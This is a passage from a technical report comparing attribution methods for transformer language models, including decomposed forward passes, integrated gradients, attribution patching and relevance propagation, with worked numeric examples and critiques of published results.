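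The rules also differ when a neuron is off. If part 2 supplied −4 instead of −2, the total input would be −1 and the output 0. The softmax and proportional rules would then give both parts a score of 0, because there is no output to divide. But part 2 is keeping the neuron off, and removing it would raise the output to 3. The Shapley values would be 1.5 for part 1 and −1.5 for part 2. DePass and DecompX therefore give a word no credit for keeping a ReLU neuron off.

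### Which slope to use

For an active ReLU neuron, the proportional slope m/q equals the local slope σ′(q), but for smooth functions the two differ. Oh and Schuler use the local slope, which replaces the function with its tangent line. This line generally does not pass through the origin, so it leaves a constant term that does not come from any part of the input.

Suppose the neuron uses SiLU, the smooth function in Llama's MLPs, and still receives 3 and −2. Its output is 0.73. The proportional scores are 2.19 and −1.46, which add up to the output. The tangent has a slope of 0.93, which gives scores of 2.78 and −1.86 and leaves a constant of −0.20 assigned to neither input. The tangent's slope describes how the output would respond to a small change in each input, whereas the proportional slope is the average slope between zero and the total input of 1.

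Both rules give awkward results when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 and −2.9, its output is 0.1 and the proportional scores are 3 and −2.9, which are 30 and −29 times the output. With ReLU, GELU and SiLU, the ratio m/q lies between 0 and 1, so no part's score can be larger in magnitude than its input. But a ranking by score would still place the part that supplied 3 far above a part that supplied 0.5, without any cancellation, to another neuron with the same effect on the logit.

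Softmax avoids this by keeping every share between 0 and 1. With inputs of 3 and −2.9, it gives part 1 almost all of the 0.1. But these shares don't show that the two inputs nearly cancel, or that the output would be thirty times larger without part 2.

### Biases and normalisation

Suppose the ReLU neuron with inputs of 3 and −2 also has a bias of −0.5, so its output is 0.5. Kobayashi and colleagues treat the bias as another part, which gives scores of 3, −2 and −0.5. Modarressi and colleagues consider dropping it, but the remaining scores would sum to 1, twice the output.

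Their preferred method, which shares out the bias vector b by absolute dot product, gives part p, with vector zₚ, this fraction of it:

ωₚ = |b · zₚ| / Σₗ |b · zₗ|

In the one-neuron example, part 1 gets three fifths of the bias and part 2 gets two fifths, so their scores become 2.7 and −2.2. The absolute values keep the weights between 0 and 1, even when the parts nearly cancel. An empty part, such as padding, gets no bias. Modarressi and colleagues chose this rule after preliminary tests and accept that others are possible. Dividing the bias this way makes the token scores add up to the logit, but it also credits tokens with a bias the model would have added anyway. Scoring the bias separately avoids this.

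Freezing the scale of normalisation preserves the sum but hides how parts affect each other through that scale. Suppose part A contributes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional state and part B contributes (0, 4). The root mean square of the combined state (3, 4) is 3.54, so RMSNorm (with γ equal to one) reduces the first coordinate from 3 to 0.85. The decomposition assigns all 0.85 to A and 0 to B. Without B, however, the root mean square would be 2.12 and the first coordinate would be 1.41, so B lowers that coordinate by 0.57 by making the state larger.

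The learned weights γ are another reason not to judge a part's importance by its length, because they enlarge some dimensions and shrink others. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the outputs of BERT's MLPs have unusually large values in a few dimensions, which the next normalisation tends to shrink. When they left out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest γ, most of the MLP's apparent effect on the mixture of words disappeared.

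Softmax shares also depend on scale. As printed, DePass's formula compares a neuron's key with each part before normalisation, although the neuron responds to the normalised state. If normalisation divides by 5, matches of 3 and −2 become 0.6 and −0.4. Softmax then gives part 1 a share of 0.731, compared with 0.993 before normalisation. The proportional share would be the same in both cases because the scale cancels. The parts add up either way, so checking their sum does not show which version of the softmax an implementation uses.

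### Gated units

Llama and most other current language models use SwiGLU, an MLP whose neurons multiply two signals. One signal, the gate, passes through SiLU, and the other, the content, does not:

m = σ(g) · c

Here σ is SiLU, and both g and c are sums over the parts of the state. This is the gate problem from the start of the report, except that the same part can now contribute to both factors.

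Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, divide the credit between the two paths. Their method carries credit backward from the output, but its rule for a neuron is easier to follow as a forward split. Part p gets two amounts:

content path: σ(g) · cₚ

gate path: c · (σ(g) / g) · gₚ

The content path freezes the gate at its actual value. The gate path freezes the content and applies the proportional rule to SiLU. Each path's contributions, summed over the parts, equal the neuron's whole output, so counting both in full would double it, and the excess would compound from layer to layer. Jantsch and colleagues therefore multiply the two amounts by weights that sum to one. Their two formulas use the same symbol for the activation, which is ambiguous, so this report uses the reading that keeps the sum correct.

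Suppose part 1 contributes 3 to the gate and 1 to the content, and part 2 contributes −2 to the gate and 2 to the content. Then g = 1, c = 3 and the output is 0.731·3 = 2.19. The table compares several ways of dividing this output between the two parts.

| Rule | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Content path only | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| Gate path only | 6.58 | −4.39 |
| Half to each path | 3.66 | −1.46 |
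| Integrated gradients from zero | 3.94 | −1.75 |
| Softmax over gate inputs | 2.18 | 0.01 |
| Softmax over content inputs | 0.59 | 1.60 |
| Fall in output when removed | 2.67 | −0.66 |

Every row except removal adds up to 2.19, within rounding, but the rules give different answers on which part contributed more and whether part 2 raised the output. Part 2 supplies most of the content but also pushes the gate towards closing. Removing it would raise the output slightly, so in this example a rule that credits only the content gives part 2's effect the wrong sign.

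Integrated gradients sets the weights of the two paths automatically. When a ReLU gate is open, each path gets exactly half. For the SiLU gate in the example, the content path gets 45% and the gate path 55%. The weights vary between neurons, whereas Jantsch and colleagues choose fixed ones. Kobayashi and colleagues mention that their method covers SwiGLU, but the models they analysed have ungated MLPs.

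It is unclear how DePass treats gates. Hong and colleagues write the MLP with one key per neuron, but each neuron in the Llama and Qwen2 models they test has both a gate vector and a content vector. The two softmax rows show that how gates are treated can reverse the ranking of the parts.

### Testing the softmax rule

Hong and colleagues chose softmax heuristically and justify it by its results. Using Llama-2-7B, they compared it with two other rules on Known_1000, a set of short factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by". The first, linear-norm, subtracts the lowest match from every match and divides the results by their sum. In the ReLU example, it would give part 1 the whole output. The second, linear-weighted, divides the activation linearly and appears to be the proportional rule.

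Each rule was used to score the tokens of a prompt, and some of the tokens were then removed. The table gives the average change in the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage of the original probability.

| Tokens removed | Softmax | Linear-norm | Linear-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored 10% | 80.8 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Highest-scored 20% | 87.1 | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Highest-scored 50% | 98.2 | 96.6 | 92.4 |
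| Lowest-scored 50% | 81.6 | 87.7 | 92.3 |
| Lowest-scored 10% | 43.5 | 54.9 | 71.6 |

A good rule should produce large changes in the first three rows and small ones in the last two. The softmax rule did best in every row. Its advantage was greatest when only 10% of the tokens were missing, which is about one token in prompts this short, so it was better at picking out the most important word.

The linear-weighted results are strange because removing the lowest-scored tenth of the tokens changed the probability more than removing the highest-scored tenth. Large negative scores may be responsible. When a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, the proportional rule can give a strongly negative score to a token that the prediction depends on elsewhere. The rule may also have been right: if the lowest-scored tokens were lowering the answer's probability, removing them should have raised it. Hong and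 colleagues measured the absolute change in probability, and their published averages do not separate rises from falls.

This is useful evidence for using softmax to rank tokens, though it comes from one model and one dataset. It is weaker evidence about the size of the scores, because a rule can rank the right token first and still exaggerate its contribution. Softmax tends to exaggerate in this way when one input is much larger than the rest.

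### Grouping and empty parts

Merging a word's tokens into one part can lower its softmax score, as in the "Catalonia" example, or raise it. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the scores of the two tokens of "Danielle" sum to 1.30, but the merged name scores 1.85. The scores of the three tokens of "Darrieux" sum to 6.05, but the merged surname scores 4.12. The other words each gained between 0.16 and 0.45, although they did not change. Only the start marker kept the same score.

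The proportional rule does not depend on how the parts are grouped, because qₚ/q is the same however the rest is divided, and the shares of two parts add up to the share of their combination. It is the only continuous rule based on the neuron's inputs with this property. If the division of the other parts makes no difference, we can merge them all into one, so a part's share can depend only on its own input and the total. If merging two parts must also add their shares, then for a given total the share must be a fixed multiple of the part's input, and that multiple must be 1/q for the shares to sum to one. Any rule that avoids the proportional rule's extreme fractions must therefore depend on the grouping.

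With softmax, the dependence grows stronger as the number of parts increases. If all the other parts have a match of zero, a part needs a match equal to the natural logarithm of their number to get half of a neuron's output. The required match is 2.2 with nine other parts, and 9.3 when DePass starts from the 11,008 neurons of an MLP layer in Llama-2-7B. Many parts with small matches can therefore together get most of the output, even when one part has a much larger match.

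This also affects how researchers run the method. Hong and colleagues explain that memory limits force them to process large sets of components one group at a time. If each run combines the remaining components into a single part, the scores will depend on group size.

The same formula gives credit to parts that contain nothing. An all-zero part has a match of zero with every neuron, and exp(0) = 1, so it gets a positive share. This is a serious problem when the parts are input tokens. At the first position of a ten-token prompt, only the first token's part is nonzero, because positions in a decoder-only model receive no information from later tokens. If that part gives a neuron an input of 1, softmax assigns it e/(e + 9) = 23% of the output. The other 77% goes to nine tokens that cannot have influenced the state. Later layers then carry this incorrect credit forward.

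An implementation can prevent this by leaving empty parts out of the softmax. Hong and colleagues' equations don't include this step, so anyone using their official code (TsinghuaC3I's Decomposed-Forward-Pass repository) should check for a mask before interpreting token scores. One simple test is to decompose the state at the first position and see whether later tokens have nonzero parts there.

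## Gradient-based attribution

A decomposed forward pass needs a rule for dividing the output of every nonlinear step. Gradient methods don't need such a rule because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes how an output responds to each input through any number of nonlinear steps.

### Input×gradient

Let F be the output and x₁, x₂ and so on the components to score. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces F with its tangent at the actual values x. Following the tangent all the way back to zero gives

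F(0) ≈ F(x) − Σₚ xₚ · ∂F/∂xₚ

and therefore

Σₚ xₚ · ∂F/∂xₚ ≈ F(x) − F(0)

Each term on the left is the input×gradient score of one component. For a token, xₚ and its derivative are vectors, and the score is their dot product.

The scores sum exactly to F(x) − F(0) if F is linear, up to a constant, between zero and x. A single score equals the effect of setting its component to zero if F is linear in that component while the others stay fixed, as in the gate example.

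Normalisation can make the sum of the scores too small. In the earlier state (3, 4), part A contributes (3, 0) and part B contributes (0, 4). If the output is the first coordinate after RMSNorm, it equals 0.85, and input×gradient gives A 0.54 and B −0.54. The scores sum to zero for any state, because rescaling the whole state leaves the normalised state unchanged. B's score is close to its removal effect of −0.57, but A's is well below its removal effect of 0.85.

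Freezing the scale in the backward pass would give 0.85 and 0, the same scores as decomposition, because the frozen step is linear. Relevance propagation also changes the backward pass at nonlinear steps.

### Saturation and noise

Gradient-based attribution can give two tokens scores of zero when either one is enough to produce the output, for instance because a prompt states the same fact twice. A simple model is y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1. The inputs sum to 2, but y stops rising at 1, so a small change in either input has no effect. Both derivatives are therefore zero, as are both input×gradient scores. Removing one token at a time also gives zero for each, although removing both would lower y from 1 to 0.

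Attention saturates in a similar way. If a head gives a token an attention weight *a*, the derivative of *a* with respect to the token's score before softmax is *a*(1 − *a*), which approaches zero as *a* approaches 1. Gradients can therefore give a token almost no credit for where a head attends, even when that token is the reason the head attends there.

Gradients can also be too large. The derivative through a deep transformer is a sum over a huge number of routes through different heads, neurons and layers. Many of the terms cancel, but a small change in the input can disrupt this cancellation. A one-dimensional example of the effect is f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x), which never differs from x by more than 0.1 but has a slope that varies between −9 and 11. At x = 1, its value is 0.95 and its input×gradient score is 9.6.

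### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* replaces the slope at one point with an average along a path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGₚ = (xₚ − x′ₚ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xₚ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For y = min(1, a + b) and a baseline of zero, both inputs equal α along the path. The derivative with respect to a is 1 until a + b reaches 1 at α = 0.5, and 0 after that. Its average over the path is 0.5 and a changes by 1, so a scores 0.5. By symmetry, b also scores 0.5, and the two scores sum to the output.

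To see why the scores always add up, follow F along the path. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

dF/dα = Σₚ (xₚ − x′ₚ) · ∂F/∂xₚ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Integrating from zero also removes the noise in the last example, giving a score of exactly f(1) − f(0) = 0.95.

Any path between the same endpoints has this property. If a rises to 1 before b changes, a scores 1 and b scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Shapley values also do this, but they can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3, the straight path gives x₁ all the credit, while the Shapley values are one half each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice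 between these answers is somewhat subjective.

Gradients have one clear advantage over sharing rules because they depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it. For positive inputs, a network could compute min(1, a + b) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) or as ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). In the first version, the neuron is off, so DePass gives neither token any credit. In the second, DePass splits each neuron's output evenly between the tokens, so each token gets 0.5. Integrated gradients gives each token 0.5 in both versions.

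### Baselines and steps for text

A black image is a natural baseline for an image model, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, but argue that it is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms. For a translation model, they zero every embedding except those of the start and end markers.

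A researcher can also average over many random baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then sum to the output minus the mean output on the baselines. Another option is to use a second prompt as the baseline, such as the same sentence with one name changed. Both ends of the path are then real text, but every token shared by the two prompts scores exactly zero because it does not change along the path.

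Whatever the baseline, the points between it and the input do not correspond to any text. Half of the embedding of "Alice" is not the embedding of any word, and the model was never trained on such vectors. The scores can therefore reflect behavior that no real prompt would produce.

RMSNorm complicates the use of a zero baseline. Scaling an embedding to a tenth of its size leaves its normalised vector the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. Much of the change in the first layer can therefore happen very close to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps may miss it.

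Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of its correct value, F(x) − F(x′), but their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass. They recommend comparing the sum with the correct value and adding steps if the two differ too much. This check detects numerical error but not a poor choice of baseline.

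### Logits and probabilities

Gradient methods can explain a probability directly, since they don't need the output to be a sum of parts. The derivative of token t's probability is

∂pₜ/∂x = pₜ · (∂zₜ/∂x − Σᵥ pᵥ · ∂zᵥ/∂x)

where v runs over the vocabulary. The derivative of the log-probability is the expression in brackets. For input×gradient, a probability and its logarithm therefore always rank the components in the same order.

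If "Alice" and "Bob" are the only plausible answers, the bracket becomes (1 − p) times the derivative of their logit difference, where p is the probability of "Alice". All three targets then produce the same ranking, but scores for the probability and the log-probability both shrink towards zero as p approaches 1, so the logit difference is a better target for comparing scores across prompts.

With integrated gradients, the choice between the probability and the logit difference can also change the ranking. Suppose the logit difference rises evenly from 0 to 6 along the path. The probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.998, and 91% of this increase happens in the first half. Scores for the probability therefore depend mostly on the half of the path nearer the baseline, where the inputs least resemble the real prompt, while scores for the logit difference depend equally on both halves.

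### Attribution patching

Activation patching, the form of ablation that overwrites an activation with its value on another prompt, needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates all of these effects together:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every activation, a on the original prompt and a′ on the other.
2. Run one backward pass on the original prompt to get the derivative of the output M with respect to every activation.
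3. Score each component by (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a.

Attribution patching is a variant of input×gradient that multiplies the gradient by the difference in a component's activation between two prompts, instead of by the activation itself. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of every head and neuron in the model.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores before softmax differ by 6, so the first has a weight of 0.998. If patching the query lowers this difference by 8, the first token's weight falls to 0.119, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. Their corrected method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after it.

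The other problem is cancellation. A component might raise the output by 5 through one route and lower it by 3 through another, for a true effect of 2. If the gradient-based estimates are 4 and −4, the component scores 0. AtP* randomly drops parts of the gradient during the backward pass, so opposite effects do not always cancel. Kramár and colleagues also propose patching random groups of the low-scoring components to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

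Researchers have also extended attribution patching to edges, the connections between one component's output and a later component's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the derivative at the later component's input. EAP-IG averages that derivative over several points between the two prompts. Because it moves everything along the path together, the amount of computation grows with the number of points but not with the number of edges. Like EAP-IG, EAP-GP (2025) aims to reduce the effect of saturation. Zhang and Wang (2026) review this work in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They credit EAP-GP with more faithful circuits but cite evidence that EAP-IG's results are unstable when the prompts or settings change.

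### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang's own contribution is to measure the error of attribution patching and correct part of it. If patching changes an activation by δ, then

true effect = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. The second is computable without building H, by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction δ. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into several steps and apply the correction at each.

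Their error measure is the average error in the scores of the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The name tasks below swap names in prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. The fact tasks replace one token with a random one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
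|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The correction works well on names in GPT-2 and Llama. A GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

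Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, so correcting only the local nonlinearity leaves most of the error in place. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function barely correlated with the curvature of the whole network (0.04), and using the local curvature for the correction produced errors above 750%.

The remaining errors on the fact tasks are puzzling. Here Zhang and Wang integrate gradients along each head's own path from a to a′, so by completeness the estimate should converge on the exact effect of patching that head as the number of steps grows. Yet with ten steps the error was still 40.6% for Gemma, and on names in Pythia it rose from 17.3% with ten steps to about 18.5% with 35. Either the output changes very abruptly along these paths, or the estimates and the exact measurements are of slightly different changes.

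The correction also has limited use because it takes at least one extra backward pass per component, which is normally more compute than the single forward pass needed to patch that component exactly. Zhang and Wang suggest flagging doubtful components by the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, but computing that ratio already requires the correction. Screening every component with ordinary attribution patching and then patching a shortlist exactly would usually make more sense. The first screening could still miss important components, a problem that the random groups in AtP* are meant to address.

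### Curvature and information loss in HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to score input tokens. Their method, published in April 2026, gives token i the score

gateᵢ · (0.5 · curvatureᵢ + 0.5 · lossᵢ)

HETA's gate is a version of attention rollout that counts only paths ending at the predicted position and weights them by the size of the vectors the heads move. The gates of all tokens sum to one. The curvature term uses random vectors to estimate the sum of the absolute second derivatives of the log-probability that involve the token's embedding. The loss term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the token masked. HETA is therefore partly an ablation method and needs an extra run for every token.

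Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term with a Taylor expansion, but the score leaves out the gradient and does not multiply the curvature by any change in the token, so it is not a Taylor estimate. All three terms are positive or zero, so a token that lowers the probability of the answer can get the same score as one that raises it. The scores do not generally sum to the output.

Curvature does not solve the saturation problem either. At a = b = 1, the second derivatives of min(1, a + b) are also zero, and masking either token leaves the output unchanged, so HETA would give both tokens a score of zero. Pramanik and colleagues use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, to illustrate why second derivatives are needed where a function is nearly flat. But at an input of −5, softplus has a second derivative of 0.0066, which is about as small as its slope of 0.0067.

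HETA beat every alternative in Pramanik and colleagues' own tests, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the test. On GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients. Soft-NC measures how the output shifts when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. In an ordinary deletion test on the same dataset, HETA scored 0.60 and integrated gradients scored 0.52.

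In a separate test, evidence for an answer was moved into a distracting prompt, and the method succeeded if any of its five highest-scored tokens came from that evidence. The full method succeeded 86% of the time. The success rate fell to 77% without the curvature (second-derivative) term, 73% without the loss term and 70% without the gate, so the curvature term contributed least.

Some of HETA's published numbers cannot be right as described. One measure adds up the normalised scores on relevant evidence and subtracts those on irrelevant text. HETA's scores are never negative and sum to one, so the result cannot exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report values from 4.25 to 5.10. They also report a runtime of 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on a single A100 GPU. Masking each token in turn would take 512,000 forward passes, or more than 1,100 per second, far more than that GPU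 can run with GPT-J. The results need independent replication before they can support choosing HETA over simpler methods.

### Splitting a probability across layers

Completeness can also apply to layers. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, June 2026) splits a predicted token's probability among the layers at which the token becomes readable. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output vectors to an intermediate state as if that state were the last.

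IG-Lens follows a path from a baseline, the average state over the prompt's positions, through the states after a chosen set of layers to the final state. It integrates the gradient of the logit-lens probability along each segment and credits the result to the layer where the segment ends. By the completeness argument, this integral is just the difference in probability between the segment's two ends:

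score of layer L = p(L) − p(previous chosen layer)

The default version therefore needs no gradients. It subtracts successive logit-lens probabilities, and the scores add up exactly because the intermediate values cancel.

Nguyen's one worked example uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The prediction of "capital" forms at a much earlier layer than that of "anoi", the end of "Hanoi". For "capital", the score at layer 12 is 0.959, which covers all layers up to and including 12 because layer 12 is the first chosen layer. For "anoi", layers 12 to 15 score 0.025, 0.015, 0.180 and 0.190, and layer 16 scores 0.59.

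These scores show when an answer becomes readable, which can be many layers after the model retrieves the information. If layer 5 retrieves a fact in a form that only layer 15 turns into a prediction, the scores attribute the prediction to layer 15. Nguyen acknowledges this and recommends other methods for measuring a layer's total effect.

Splitting a probability also makes a layer's score depend on the layers before it. Suppose three successive layers each raise the logit difference between two answers by 3, starting from −3. The probability goes from 0.047 to 0.5, 0.953 and 0.998. The first two layers score 0.453 each and the third only 0.045, although all three contributed equally to the logits. Nguyen proposes checking whether ablating the layers with high scores lowers the probability most, but has not yet reported such a test.

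## Carrying credit backward from the output

A decomposed forward pass carries parts of the input towards the output, while backpropagation carries derivatives from the output back towards the input. If a researcher freezes every nonlinear step, the two methods compute the same product in opposite directions, so each part gets the same score from both.

### The same scores by two routes

Freezing a network means holding its attention weights, its normalisation scales and each neuron's slope m/q at their values from the original run. Every step then multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, and so does the network as a whole. Suppose the state has two coordinates and the network's matrix is

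J = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]

which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + 2x₂, x₂). The output is the sum of the two final coordinates, so the output direction is w = (1, 1). The original state is (1, 2), with the parts (1, 0) and (0, 2).

The forward route pushes each part through the network and compares the result with w:

J(1, 0) = (1, 0), and (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1

J(0, 2) = (4, 2), and (4, 2) · (1, 1) = 6

The backward route pulls w through the network first, using the transpose of J (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped), and compares the result with each part:

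Jᵀ(1, 1) = (1, 3)

(1, 3) · (1, 0) = 1

(1, 3) · (0, 2) = 6

The scores agree because w · (J xₚ) = (Jᵀw) · xₚ for any matrix J and any part xₚ. With many layers, the backward route applies the transposed layer matrices in reverse order.

The vector (1, 3) is the gradient of the frozen network's output. A decomposition that uses proportional shares is therefore input×gradient on a frozen network, and the two families differ only in what they hold constant. Oh and Schuler's decomposition is also input×gradient, but it freezes only the attention weights and normalisation scales, while the neurons keep their true derivative.

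The forward route also gives each part's vector at every layer, such as (4, 2) for the second part. A researcher has to choose the parts in advance but can compare their vectors with any output token or probe direction afterwards. The backward route requires choosing the output in advance, but its vector (1, 3) can then score any part, including one chosen after the run. For example, (0.5, 0.5) scores 2. A backward pass also produces such a vector at every layer, so one pass can score the heads of layers 5 and 20, whereas DePass would need a new split for each layer.

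The forward route therefore suits a few parts and many outputs, and the backward route suits many parts and one output.

DePass has no backward equivalent because its softmax shares are not linear. In the toy model from earlier, tokens 1 and 2 supplied 3 and 1.5 before the neuron, and DePass gave them final scores of 4.47 and 1.83. In effect, it multiplied the first part by 1.49 and the second by 1.22. A backward pass would multiply both parts by the same number. With the proportional rule, that number is 1.4 (1 for the residual stream plus 0.4 for the neuron), and the scores are 4.2 and 2.1. No single backward vector can multiply the two parts by different numbers, so DePass has to carry every part forward.

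DecompX comes closer. Its proportional shares are linear, so a backward pass could reproduce its token scores, apart from its way of dividing biases.

### Relevance propagation as a modified gradient

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also carries credit backward from the output. Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to score the pixels that an image classifier relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads in transformers, stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest instead of continuing to the input.

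LRP starts with the output as its total relevance and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. For a linear layer with outputs qⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ, each output hands its relevance Rⱼ to its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢWᵢⱼ / (qⱼ + ε·sign(qⱼ))

The small number ε prevents division by zero. In the example above, the network turns (1, 2) into (5, 2), so the output is 7 and the final coordinates have relevance 5 and 2. Of the 5, 1 comes from x₁ and 4 from x₂. The 2 comes entirely from x₂. With ε = 0, x₁ therefore receives 1 and x₂ receives 4 + 2 = 6, the same scores as before.

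Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that this is no coincidence. Let cⱼ = Rⱼ/qⱼ be the relevance per unit of activation. With ε = 0, the rule becomes

cᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ cⱼ

which is how backpropagation passes a derivative through a linear layer. Relevance is then the activation times this derivative. The gradient form involves no division, so it needs no ε. That is an advantage, because ε absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 0.1, the two scores in the example would be 0.98 and 5.83, for a total of 6.81 instead of 7.

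Biases also absorb relevance, because bⱼ is part of qⱼ but belongs to no input. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores sum exactly to the logit only when all biases are zero, and suggest zeroing the biases to check an implementation.

The nonlinear steps need rules of their own. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the usual ones for transformers, each of which amounts to treating something as a constant in the backward pass:

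| Step | Treated as a constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale |
| Activation function of a neuron | The ratio of its output to its input, m/q |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Gate times content | Half of the product |

The rule for activation functions is called the identity rule because a neuron's output passes all its relevance to the neuron's input. The linear layer below then divides that relevance among the parts of the input in proportion to what each contributed. For the ReLU neuron with inputs of 3 and −2 and an output of 1, the parts receive relevance of 3 and −2, so the two rules together are the proportional rule that DecompX and Kobayashi and colleagues use.

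Other rules for linear layers give more weight to positive contributions. One ignores every negative contribution and would assign 1 and 0 to the two parts. Arras and colleagues note that such rules suit convolutional image models, whereas the basic rule works well for text.

In practice, a researcher can rewrite each nonlinear step so that its value stays the same but its derivative changes. For an activation function, the rewritten step is

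m = q · [m/q]

where the brackets mark a value that the software treats as a constant. Ordinary backpropagation does the rest, and multiplying the result by any layer's activations gives that layer's relevance. Arras and colleagues found this faster than an existing toolbox that overrides the backward step of every layer.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same formulation to forecasting models. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples to estimate how much the forecast depends on that input. Taking absolute values discards the signs, so these averages no longer add up to the forecast.

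LRP conserves the number it starts with, so the choice of that number matters. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. Chen and colleagues found that starting from the raw logit made the token scores sum to a negative number on 99.5% of examples and nearly reversed the ranking of tokens. Subtracting the average logit across the vocabulary from the starting logit avoids this.

### AttnLRP and the version with fixed attention

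A head's output is a product of attention weights and values, so LRP needs a rule for dividing relevance between the two. In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed treating the weights as constants, which gives all the relevance to the values. Arras and colleagues call this version simply LRP, and Chen and colleagues call it CP-LRP. DePass also treats the weights as constants.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) splits the relevance equally between the values and the attention weights, then carries the attention weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. In the gate example, where token A sets the gate to 1 and token B supplies the content of 3, AttnLRP would give each token 1.5, while fixed attention would give 0 to A and 3 to B.

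The equal split conserves relevance, but AttnLRP's step through the softmax, which uses plain input×gradient, does not. Softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output can't be attributed to any of them. Arras and colleagues compare this to a bias that absorbs part of the relevance.

They also compared the two versions on subject-verb agreement. The sentences come from Wikipedia and contain at least one misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Each method attributed the logit difference between the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens, and it succeeded if one of its two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject.

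AttnLRP did better than fixed attention on BERT-base (77.5% against 68.8%) and Llama-3.2-1B (88.4% against 69.0%), but worse on GPT-2 small (70.5% against 73.8%). Within each family, the ranking was the same for larger models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs between families.

Llama's gated MLPs are one possible reason for the large gap on that model, because they contain products, as attention does. Arras and colleagues describe the two versions as using different rules for products in general. If they applied those rules to the MLPs too, the Llama comparison changes the treatment of both attention and the MLPs. BERT and GPT-2 have no such gates, so this would not explain why their results point in opposite directions.

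On GPT-2, both versions performed worse than ALTI-Logit, a hybrid method. ALTI-Logit traces credit back through attention with the attention weights fixed, but stops at each MLP and doesn't divide its contribution among the input tokens. The token and MLP scores sum to the logit. If an MLP at the final position retrieves "Paris" after reading "France", the MLP, not "France", gets the credit for that step. This may do little harm for verb agreement, which mostly requires carrying the subject's number to the verb.

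### Relevance in place of gradients in patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of overwriting an activation a with its value a′ from another prompt by multiplying the difference by a gradient. RelP keeps the procedure but replaces the gradient with the backward vector of LRP, called the propagation coefficient ρ:

score = (a′ − a) · ρ

RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. If a′ is zero, the score is the component's relevance with the sign reversed, so relevance is also RelP's estimate of the effect of setting the component to zero.

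The true gradient is the best guide to the effect of a small change, but patching often makes large changes, so altering the gradient could improve the estimate. The table compares the two estimates for single steps.

| Step and change | True effect | Gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, state goes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), first coordinate | 0.283 | 0.317 | 0.283 |
| SiLU neuron, input goes from 1 to 0 | −0.73 | −0.93 | −0.73 |
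| SiLU neuron, input goes from 1 to 2 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
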